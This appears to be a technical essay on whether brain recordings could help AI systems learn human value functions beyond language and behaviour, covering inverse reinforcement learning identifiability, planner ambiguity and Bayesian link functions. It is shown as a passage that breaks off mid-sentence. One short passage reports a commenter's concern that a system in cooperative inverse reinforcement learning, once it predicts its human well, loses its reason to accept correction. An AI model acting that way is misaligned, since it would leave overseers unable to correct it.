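# Using brain data to learn human value functions: what neural information could add to language and behaviour

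## The proposal and the two claims inside it

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from data about them. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. So far, the data has been almost entirely language and behaviour, such as what people write, what they buy and which of two answers they prefer. Some alignment researchers want to add recordings of brain activity, which they hope could narrow down what a person values further than words and choices can.

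Developers use value learning, in which a system learns values from people, because nobody can list everything they care about. A system that pursues an incomplete list with enough skill will sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. A cleaning robot with instructions about dirt but none about keepsakes will throw away a child's drawing along with the crumbs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique for chatbots, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that earn high ratings. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and suggests that this is one reason models still misjudge human preferences in new or ambiguous situations.

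There is also some doubt about which values AI systems should learn. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that writers often rely on an intuitive understanding of "human values". They add that it is far from obvious that AI systems should follow human preferences at all, since some humans are sadists. A method that accurately learned a sadist's values would succeed at value learning without benefiting other people.

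### Value function, reward function and state value

What value learning is after is a person's value function: a function that takes an outcome and returns how good that outcome is by the person's own values. Two quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, sit close enough to it to cause confusion. A reward function gives the immediate reward r for a state or an action. State value, written V(s), is the total reward expected from a state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

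V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means "on average" and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a father gets up at six on a Saturday to drive his daughter to swimming practice. The alarm is unpleasant, so its reward is, say, −3. Coffee follows at +1, then watching his daughter swim at +4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the state value of being awake at six is −3 + 0.9 + 3.24, or about 1.1, so the state is worth being in even though its immediate reward is negative.

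His value function is different again. Suppose he cares that his daughter grows up able to swim. He cares about this even for the years after his death, when he can receive no reward. He also cares that she really can swim, not just that he believes she can, although the two cases might feel exactly alike to him. The sum of every pleasant and unpleasant moment he will ever have, even if predicted perfectly, could therefore be the same for two outcomes that he values differently.

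A designer can of course write a reward function that covers such outcomes, and then it coincides with the value function. Researchers who infer a reward function from someone's behaviour usually hope for just that. A reward signal found in a brain carries no such guarantee. It might track the alarm clock, or the whole morning, and in neither case would it settle what the father thinks of his daughter's future. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning call V(s) the "value function", which does not help.)

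### What Long proposed

The best-known statement of the idea is *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (Long, 2021), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often try out ideas. Robert Long wrote it under the name Robbo and credited most of its ideas to conversations with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. A brain-computer interface is any system that records neural activity and passes it to a computer. Long proposed using these recordings as data for alignment techniques, which are short of good data about humans. He set aside two more ambitious hopes for the technology, that it might make humans more intelligent or "merge" them with AI systems. His proposal requires reading from the brain but not writing to it.

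The post covers value learning only briefly. Long reports a hope he had heard from other researchers, that neural information could "constrain the set of possible value functions that could be learned". The idea is that it could rule out some of the value functions that fit a person's behaviour. A man who eats a vegetarian lunch every day may care about animals, his cholesterol or the price. Each is a different candidate value function that fits his lunches, but they would not all predict the same choice if somebody offered him a free steak. Observing more of his usual lunches may never separate the candidates, but a new kind of evidence, such as brain data, might.

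Long suggested two other uses. A model that learns by imitating human language could also learn to imitate some of the accompanying brain activity, an idea with a precursor in the essay *WBE and DRL*. When a human judge approves or rejects an AI system's actions, the judge's neural response could provide a richer signal than a yes or no.

Long called all of these proposals very sketchy and doubted that anyone could say much more about the one on value learning without detailed ideas about how brains represent value. But he added that the extra information might be useful whether or not it makes sense to think of "reading" value representations in the brain.

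### The weak claim and the strong claim

That remark separates two claims that enthusiasts and critics both tend to conflate. The weak claim is that neural data adds evidence, so a recording of a person's brain helps rule out some candidate value functions even given everything the person has said and done. The strong claim is that the brain contains a representation of value that somebody could read with good enough instruments and analysis.

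Donoso's notation makes the weak claim more precise. Let B(t) be everything a person's brain does over time, A(t) the person's observable actions, and B\*(t) whatever the instruments record. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t) that leaves most of it out. Donoso hypothesises that B\*(t) contains elements of B(t) that are missing from A(t). This is almost certainly true, but the weak claim also requires that some of these elements bear on what the person values, and that a learning system can separate them from irrelevant activity, such as the visual cortex's response to wallpaper.

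The weak claim can hold without the strong one. If a woman reaches for the sugar but puts salt in her coffee, a system that watches only her choices would wrongly infer that she likes salty coffee. But when people perceive that they have made a mistake, their brains produce an error-related potential. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp within half a second of the wrong action. A system with access to that signal could mark the choice as a slip and discard the inference, even though nobody has located or read her preference for sugar in her brain.

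Her face would have revealed it too, which is a fair point against the electrodes. Long lists video, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance as other sources of data about people. In 2021 the safety researchers he had asked knew of no alignment work that used them, partly because so much could still be done with language alone, and more cheaply. The weak claim is therefore interesting only if brain recordings add something beyond these measures, and not just beyond what a person types.

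The strong claim assumes much more and would be much more useful if true. *Neuroscience and Alignment*, a LessWrong post, presents a hopeful version, treating the human brain as a working example of a value-aligned system. If the brain holds "clean values or generators of values", researchers could study only that mechanism. If it does not, the author becomes pessimistic about alignment in general, reasoning that reproducing human morality would then take everything the brain does, and only a whole-brain emulation would be safely human in its values.

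The pessimistic half of this argument seems hasty. Producing a person's tastes may take a whole brain, but describing them takes far less, as people show when they choose good presents for their friends. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the hopeful half is ambiguous. It could mean that values are represented so cleanly that a neuroscientist could find them by working upwards from the neurons. Or it could mean that values can be separated from the rest of the brain's activity only after someone has decided what counts as a value, in which case researchers would still have to answer that philosophical question even with better recordings.

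If the strong claim is true, the weak one very probably is too, because a readable record of what someone values would be excellent evidence about their values. But evidence against the strong claim is only slight evidence against the weak one. A brain might compute how much a person likes something afresh each time, in many places at once, without anything that deserves to be called a value representation, and still produce signals that distinguish a slip from a choice.

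### Objections to the whole idea

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, reached a sceptical verdict in the same year as Long. The writer doubts the strong claim because the brain seems unlikely to hold final values in a usable form, cleanly separated from the means to them and from habits of action. A broader argument is that a person at a keyboard can probably do everything a person with an implant can, such as giving feedback to an AI system, only more slowly. Brain-computer interfaces would then speed people up by a constant factor, and an AI system that became faster or more capable by the same factor would cancel that gain.

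This second argument works well against talk of merging with machines, but when used against the weak claim, it assumes that claim is false. If the person could have typed everything relevant in a recording, then the recording only saves time. The weak claim is that the person could not have typed some of it, because people misremember their reasons or never had access to them. Whether this is true is an empirical question.

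A later objection by niplav is harder to answer. In a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, someone suggested that alignment is difficult because AI models would struggle to understand human values. niplav argued that the difficulty is getting an AI system's thinking to aim at anything at all. If that is right, both claims about neural data could be true, and developers with a perfect copy of someone's value function would still lack a reliable way to aim a system at it.

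A commenter on Long's post also worried that more data could make some systems worse. One example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system defers to a human because it is uncertain what the human wants. Once it can predict the human accurately, it loses that reason to accept correction. The commenter concluded that value learning needs methods backed by an argument that more data leads to better outcomes, and brain recordings would be a demanding test of any such method.

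### A workshop's ranking

In January 2023 sixteen technical researchers and domain specialists spent two hours on the wider question of what neurotechnology could do for alignment. They sorted their ideas into six clusters, according to the write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*:

- interfaces that extract human knowledge, including knowledge of values
- neurotechnology that enhances human abilities
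- research into how humans form values
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking
- whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software
- interfaces that turn brain activity into a reward signal for training AI systems

Small groups then ranked the clusters, each group on a different measure. The clusters expected to help alignment most were also ranked least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was the exception, because it ranked low on feasibility but not correspondingly high on expected impact.

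This ranking of six items records only the informed opinion of a few people in one afternoon. The organisers had told participants to judge feasibility on the assumption that sufficiently good neurotechnology and AI methods already existed. The low marks therefore reflect doubts about the neuroscience and about alignment itself more than doubts about the instruments.

### What the instruments can record

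The main methods of recording brain activity without surgery are electroencephalography (EEG), functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The other main methods need electrodes inside the skull.

| Method | What it measures | How finely | How much of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at 20 to 256 electrodes on the scalp | Milliseconds; a few centimetres | Mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer |
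| fNIRS | Blood oxygen, from the absorption of near-infrared light | 2 to 10 readings a second; coarse in space | Surface cortex; weak beyond 1.5–2 cm beneath the skull |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, from its magnetic effects | Seconds; about a millimetre | The whole brain, deep structures included |
| Surface and depth electrodes | Summed voltage of roughly 500,000 nearby neurons | Milliseconds; several cubic millimetres | Only where surgeons place them |
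| Implanted microelectrodes | Firing of single neurons or small groups | Milliseconds; a single neuron | A tiny volume; one widely used array has 96 electrodes |

Most of these figures come from Jain and colleagues and from Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*. The EEG electrode counts are from *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (2026), and the millimetre figure for fMRI is from the workshop write-up.

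fMRI and fNIRS are slow partly because both measure changes in the blood, and the blood response that fMRI measures peaks three to six seconds after the neurons have been active. A faster scanner would only sample the same response more often. Someone who is tempted by a cake and then decides against it may have done both before the response to the temptation has peaked.

Implants avoid the delay but cover less of the brain. Most people with surface or depth electrodes are epilepsy patients, whose doctors choose the sites to find the source of the seizures. Some areas may therefore go unsampled, as *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) notes. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the largest piece of human cortex that anyone has mapped in full detail, about one cubic millimetre, held some 16,000 identified cells. An implant that recorded every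 one of them would still miss nearly all of the brain's hundred billion or so neurons. There are also few implants to learn from. In November 2026 the company Neuralink announced approval for what it called the first pivotal US trial of an implantable brain-computer interface, and Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, puts the company's participants to date at a little over thirty. The implant is meant to let people with paralysis control digital devices, not to study what they value.

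These limits matter more for the strong claim than for the weak one. Of the regions that Donoso lists as involved in valuation, the ventral striatum and the amygdala are too deep in the brain for fNIRS to reach, and he suggests using fMRI to record them together with the frontal areas. Reading a value representation will probably require an fMRI scanner or surgically implanted electrodes. The weak claim is easier to test, since any signal will do if it adds something to language and behaviour. In Long's view, even toy experiments with EEG or fNIRS would teach researchers a lot, though he did not know what resolution value learning would require. Such experiments now exist. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used fNIRS signals to estimate how well an AI agent was performing. In August 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean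 university, and Microsoft Research Asia published a paper titled "Neural Value Alignment".

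## Why choices and words leave a value function undetermined

How much neural data could add depends on how much language and behaviour leave undetermined. The standard tool for behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain what a person does.

Inferring what people value from their choices can work very well. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But trips are a favourable case because the destination is known and almost every traveller wants to reach it, whereas most of what people value comes with no such stated goal.

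### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out a problem in which only the reward function is unknown. The observer knows which states a person can be in, which actions are available, how likely each action is to lead to each state, and the discount factor γ. The observer also knows the person's policy, the rule that gives the action they take in each state, and assumes that it is optimal.

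Call the person's chosen action in every state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. If R lists the reward in each state, the state values are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and the policy is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The condition requires the person's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to. If every reward is zero, all state values are zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds whatever the person does. Someone to whom nothing matters has no reason to act differently. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible.

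The zero reward is fairly easy to rule out. Most current methods assume that people choose noisily, taking an action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward they can expect after taking it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward no longer explains all behaviour under such a model. Someone with a constant reward would choose at random, which people mostly don't do.

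Economists developed the same model independently and call it dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions make identical predictions, although they explain the noise differently. Economists attribute it to passing tastes that the observer cannot see, while the machine learning version gives the person a bonus for being unpredictable. No record of orders can show whether someone who orders fish on some Fridays and steak on others has cravings that come and go or just likes variety.

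A more stubborn ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Optimal behaviour stays the same whatever Φ is. Suppose a woman at home can go to a café either directly or after stopping at the gym, and her outing ends at the café. Coffee has a reward of 5 and the gym has a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at home and at the gym, and 0 at the café.

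| | Original reward r | Shaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 5 | 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 |
| Home to gym | 1 | 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 |
| Gym to café | 5 | 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 |
| Total, straight to café | 5 | 0 |
| Total, gym first | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 |

Under r she loves coffee and quite likes the gym, while under r′ coffee is worth nothing to her. She goes to the gym first either way, and because the margin is 0.5 in both columns, a noisy chooser would skip the gym equally often under each. The choices match because the potentials cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state she enters, and the next step subtracts it as she leaves. This leaves only minus the potential of her starting point, which is the same for every route.

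The two columns predict different behaviour when the world changes. Suppose the café starts closing early, so that a trip to the gym leaves no time for coffee. She would give up the gym if r is right, since 5 is more than 1, but the coffee if r′ is right. An AI system that had learned the wrong column would plan her afternoons correctly under the old hours and make the wrong choice under the new ones. As Rawat and Rust explain, rewards that are equivalent in one environment can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences.

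The ambiguity arises because, in the noisy model, behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state. With ten states and four actions in each, behaviour gives three differences per state, or 30 in total, from which to work out 40 rewards. Φ supplies the ten missing numbers, one per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, shaping is the only ambiguity apart from rewards for situations that never arise.

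*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the same fact by stating that, for any assumed set of state values, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour. The observer therefore lacks the state values, which is one reason to hope for a brain signal that tracks them.

### Pinning the reward down

Economists usually fill in the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a study of serial fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), who assumed that readers can always stop and that stopping has a reward of zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that fixing an average reward in each state is enough. In the café example, knowing that coffee is worth 5 would rule out the right-hand column. But if the anchor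 is wrong, the model gets the rewards wrong while still fitting the behaviour perfectly.

Observing the person in a different environment avoids this kind of guess. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. How the environments differ matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first is consistent with some rewards that fail in the second, whereas a reward taught in the second works in both.

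*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) goes further by having the learner create new environments for the agent it is studying. It also aims for less than the exact reward function. This is sensible because an AI system needs to know someone's rewards only well enough to make the decisions it faces, and Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations hold even when the rewards remain ambiguous.

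Experimenters can test human values in only a limited range of environments. They can change a café's opening hours, but they cannot rerun a woman's life with a different childhood to find out whether she would still want children.

### The planner nobody can see

These results also assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the full policy π knows only that p(R) = π.

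Knowing a person's policy π doesn't rule out any reward function R, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. So an observer who assumes nothing about planners can attribute any values to anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

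The obvious reply is that a sensible observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

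- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that does π regardless
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for doing whatever π prescribes, with a planner that grabs the smallest

A preference for simplicity also does not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Suppose the woman instead dislikes the gym (−1), loathes coffee (−5) and plans perversely, always choosing the option with the worst total. Going straight to the café gives −5 and going to the gym first gives −5.5, so she goes to the gym first. When the café starts closing early, she chooses coffee at −5 over the gym at −1, as would a woman who loved coffee and planned well. The two women behave identically in every environment, so watching them in more environments doesn't help. Simplicity doesn't separate them either, because their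 descriptions are about equally long: the perverse one needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. They also conjecture that the pair most people would accept as a fair description of a human is much more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to sway judgments. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

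An observer can rule out the perverse planner by assuming that people get what they want more often than what they hate. Nothing in the behaviour justifies that assumption, but it is a safe one. Subtler cases are harder, such as a man who pays for a year's gym membership and goes twice. Perhaps he values fitness and is bad at acting on it, or perhaps he prefers to rest and joined to placate his doctor. Both explanations assume a fairly normal planner, so the earlier assumption doesn't decide between them. An assistant would book him a trainer if it believed the first and cancel his membership if it believed the second.

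People constantly make such judgments about each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the algorithm inside a person's head as another source of evidence, which might distinguish between reward functions that behaviour alone cannot.

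### How wrong a model of people can be

If a developer builds in a model of how people plan, that model will be imperfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much this matters, and proves one alarming result and one encouraging one.

When actions vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. In the simplest example, someone picks a setting between 0 and 1. She prefers low settings but greatly overrates a narrow band of settings at the top of the range. The band can be so narrow that a model without this quirk still describes her choices almost perfectly. If an observer sees only one choice and it falls inside the band, the observer concludes that she prefers high settings.

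This person is contrived, as Hong and colleagues point out, because her quirk sits exactly where the data happens to be. The encouraging result excludes people like her. Write θ for the numbers that define the reward function, θ\* for their true values and θ̂ for the inferred ones. Then, on average over possible datasets,

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halving this error halves the bound on the squared reward error. The constant c is larger when the evidence more sharply distinguishes the right θ from other values.

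This result depends on a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Most people's ice cream choices would satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which sensible behaviour violates it, because going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between.

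They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The hidden reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model of the player from near-perfect play towards how people actually played, the estimate of the pad's position improved. They saw no sign of small modelling errors causing large errors in the estimate.

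That is good evidence that better models of people are worth building. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right. They also measure the model's error at the person's true reward. The researchers could check the landing pad's position, but nobody knows a person's true reward in advance. A model that assumes competent planning fits the perverse coffee-hater's behaviour perfectly, yet its error at her true reward is very large.

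Skalse and Abate (2022) write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models of how preferences produce behaviour are well known to be misspecified in most applications. Sometimes no choice of rewards can make up for a bias that the model leaves out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention on a road with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. An observer who assumes full attention might infer from the driver's path that he likes driving over ice, but even adding such rewards to the model does not reproduce how he drives.

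A person's bias can be helpful if the observer understands it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues, who found that a correctly modelled irrational person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one. This is plausible because many reward functions can share the same best plan, while mistakes may depend on the details of the reward function.

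It may also be possible to infer rewards without modelling the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that the system learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it recovers rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allow. But it needs training examples with known rewards, and new behaviour must be of the same kind as the behaviour it was trained on. Researchers can create such examples for a simple task by telling volunteers to move a block and recording their attempts, even poor ones. They have no comparable way to establish the right answer for whether someone should move to Leeds to be near her mother.

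### What words add

Language can fill several of the gaps described so far. The quickest way to find out whether the woman cares about coffee is to ask her, and we can use her stated reasons to choose between reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well. Her answer to "what would you do if the café closed early?" stands in for observing her in a second environment. When the man with the gym membership says that he keeps meaning to go, he is describing his planner as well as his values. People can also reflect and say that they wish they wanted something else, which is hard to express through everyday choices.

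Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem technically still applies to what people say, because speech is part of a person's full policy. A sufficiently perverse planner could make her misreport everything she cares about. Taking people at their word is therefore another normative assumption. It is a very good one most of the time, and the practical question is where it fails.

Asking people about their values sometimes fails because their answers depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Schuman and Ludwig (1983), who found that people's assessments of their own values shifted with the order of the questions. The title of that paper, *The norm of even-handedness in surveys as in life*, suggests social pressure as a cause. Someone who has just demanded a right for their own side may feel awkward about refusing it to the other, and so answer differently than if that question had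 come first. A system that treated both answers as accurate would learn two different value functions from the same person.

Reflection doesn't always settle what people value either. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them. Reflection may be supposed to change people's minds in this way, but it means that what a person would want on reflection depends partly on who presents the arguments.

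People also misjudge their own planners. They have a bias blind spot, a tendency to overlook their own biases, so their self-reports are unreliable where the observer most needs help. They also leave many of their values unstated. Few parents have ever written down that a cleaning robot should spare their child's drawings, and some would discover how much they cared only after the drawings were gone. A better questionnaire would help with values people know they hold but haven't mentioned, but it would help less with values they have never noticed.

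### What text-trained models already know

Language models already contain much of what people mean by doing an everyday task properly, which changes what counts as a gap in a value function. Rawat and Rust quote a 2017 complaint by Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on what reward function to use for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Schwarzer and colleagues describe how, by 2025 and 2026, a growing number of robotics researchers were giving a pretrained model an instruction in ordinary language and letting it supply the rewards. Any current chatbot, if asked whether a robot cleaning a table should throw away a child's drawing, will advise against it.

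Text also contains judgments about planners, which behaviour lacks. In novels, advice columns and court reports, people judge whether someone meant to do something, was too drunk to know better or will regret it later. A model trained on such text can learn many of the normative assumptions that people share. Developers who rely on it are assuming that those shared judgments are roughly right. This is a far better assumption than that the simplest explanation of behaviour is right.

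The weak claim about neural data is therefore harder to support than it was when Long wrote his post in 2021. A brain recording now has to add something to what a person does and says, and to what a language model could guess from both. That guess will often be good, because most people's values are not very unusual. It will be worst where a person differs from others like her and has never said so. For example, a model is unlikely to have learned from its training data that her real reason for going to the gym is to see the man at the front desk.

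## How a neural measurement can narrow the candidates

A brain recording can separate two candidate value functions only if they predict different recordings. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise this idea by treating each source of data as a way of sorting reward functions into groups whose members would all have produced the same data. With noisy choices, for instance, a reward function falls in the same group as all its potential-shaped variants. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources group the candidates differently, and neither grouping is just a finer version of the other, combining the sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

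They add that most of the sources they studied, such as demonstrations and comparisons, have similar blind spots as long as the environment stays the same. Brain recordings are attractive because their blind spots might differ. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a correct account of how the data arises, neither of which neuroscientists have.

### The joint likelihood

With limited data, an observer has to work with probabilities. Let R be a reward function, p a planner and ℓ a link function, the assumed relation between the recorded signal and the value it is taken to measure. The probability of everything observed is then

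P(behaviour, neural signal | R, p, ℓ) = P(behaviour | R, p) × P(neural signal | behaviour, R, p, ℓ).

The observer gives each combination of R, p and ℓ a prior probability, multiplies it by this likelihood, and adds up the results over all planners and link functions to find how probable each R is. Inverse reinforcement learning already uses the behaviour term. The neural term helps only where it differs between candidates that explain the behaviour equally well. A motor cortex signal showing that someone's hand moved towards the cake does not help, because every candidate that predicts the movement also predicts the signal.

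Psychologists have used likelihoods like this for years in what they call joint modelling. *Identifying relationships between cognitive processes across tasks, contexts, and time* (2019) describes how the method estimates a model of behaviour and a model of neural data together, so that each informs the other. The modeller usually chooses the link function. According to *Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Physiological Signals* (2024), such models typically tie a known feature of the neural data to a hidden psychological quantity by a prescribed relationship, most often a linear one. That may be good enough for studying how fast people make decisions, but when the hidden quantity is what someone values, the inferred values depend heavily on the relationship the modeller chose.

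### Cake or salad

Suppose a man in a canteen usually takes cake instead of salad. Hypothesis A is that he values cake more. Hypothesis B is that he values salad more but acts on impulse when he sees the cake. Both hypotheses predict that he will choose cake at the same rate, so we can't tell from his choices which is right, and we initially treat them as equally likely.

Now suppose a decoder reads a signal from his brain whenever he looks at the two dishes, and the signal favours one of them. Decoding is unreliable, so A predicts that the signal will favour salad on 40% of viewings and B predicts 60%. It favours salad on 12 viewings out of 20. Every viewing that favours salad multiplies the odds on B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every viewing that favours cake divides them by 1.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore

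1.5¹² ÷ 1.5⁸ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1,

and even odds become an 84% probability for B.

This calculation assumes that the signal tracks value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it tracks healthiness instead, in which case it favours salad 60% of the time under both hypotheses. The result is then equally likely under B whichever of the two the signal tracks. Under A, the result is a fifth as likely as under B if the signal tracks value, and just as likely if it tracks healthiness. Averaged over the two cases, the result is about 0.6 times as likely under A as under B. The likelihood ratio in favour of B falls to 1.67, and the probability of B falls to 63%.

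Scanning the man for longer would hardly help. If the signal keeps favouring salad 60% of the time, the ratio approaches 2 and the probability approaches 67%, but neither can go higher, because a healthiness signal would also explain the data under A. The next twenty viewings would be better used to test the link function. The experimenters could show him boiled kale, which he hates and never eats, next to buttered toast. A value signal should favour the kale about 40% of the time and a healthiness signal about 60%. If the signal favours the kale 8 times out of 20, the probability that it tracks value rises from 50% to 84%, and the earlier result regains much of its strength as evidence.

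| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 viewings of cake and salad, link function known | 5.1 | 84% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the signal tracks healthiness | 1.67 | 63% |
| 40 viewings (24 for salad), same doubt | 1.92 | 66% |
| 20 viewings, plus 20 of kale and toast | 3.0 | 75% |

All these figures are for independent viewings. If the man had just eaten a large breakfast, his fullness would affect every viewing in the session, and twenty viewings would provide less information than twenty independent ones.

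The kale test also relies on his words and behaviour, because the experimenters calibrate the signal in cases where nobody doubts what he wants, then use it in cases where people do. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the link function is the same in both. A signal could track value for kale and toast but respond mainly to temptation when there is cake on the table.

### What an unknown link function leaves open

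An observer who assumes nothing about the link function learns nothing from the recording. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners also applies here, because for any reward function, some link function would generate the observed signal regardless of that reward function. But an observer who knows only that the signal rises with value can distinguish a woman who loves coffee from the perverse planner who loathes it and orders it anyway. No amount of behavioural evidence could distinguish the two.

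In 2007 the economists Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, worked out how much a signal can reveal when the form of the link function is unknown. Their signal was the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. A leading hypothesis holds that it reports the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. Caplin and Dean imagine a person who holds a lottery ticket and then finds out which prize it has won, so that the dopamine response depends on both the prize and the lottery. If the hypothesis is right, the responses must meet three conditions:

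- If one prize causes a larger response than another when both could have come from a given lottery, it does so for every lottery that offers both.
- If a prize causes a larger response coming from one lottery than from another, so does any other prize that both lotteries offer.
- Prizes that the person was certain to receive all cause the same response, however large they are.

Caplin and Dean prove, given two technical assumptions about continuity, that responses meeting these conditions are exactly the ones a prediction error could generate. Data that clearly break a condition would therefore refute the hypothesis under any link function, straight or curved.

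Data that pass determine the order of the rewards but not the size of the differences between them, since any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards fits just as well. Caplin and Dean point out that neuroscientists commonly read a larger dopamine response as a larger difference in reward, which requires further assumptions. The size of these differences matters when an AI system acts for someone. Suppose she prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and Leeds to staying at home. That order doesn't determine whether the system should give up a guaranteed week in Leeds for an even chance of Rome or staying at home.

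Some common measurements cannot be tested this way. EEG researchers often study the feedback-related negativity, the difference between the brain's responses to good and bad outcomes. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* explains that this difference cannot be checked against the condition about lotteries, because that condition has to hold for wins and losses separately. One study that separated them found that the probability of an outcome affected the response to wins but not to losses.

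### Working backwards from prediction errors

If a recording did give prediction errors on a proper numerical scale, it might seem easy to recover the rewards. When someone moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the prediction error is

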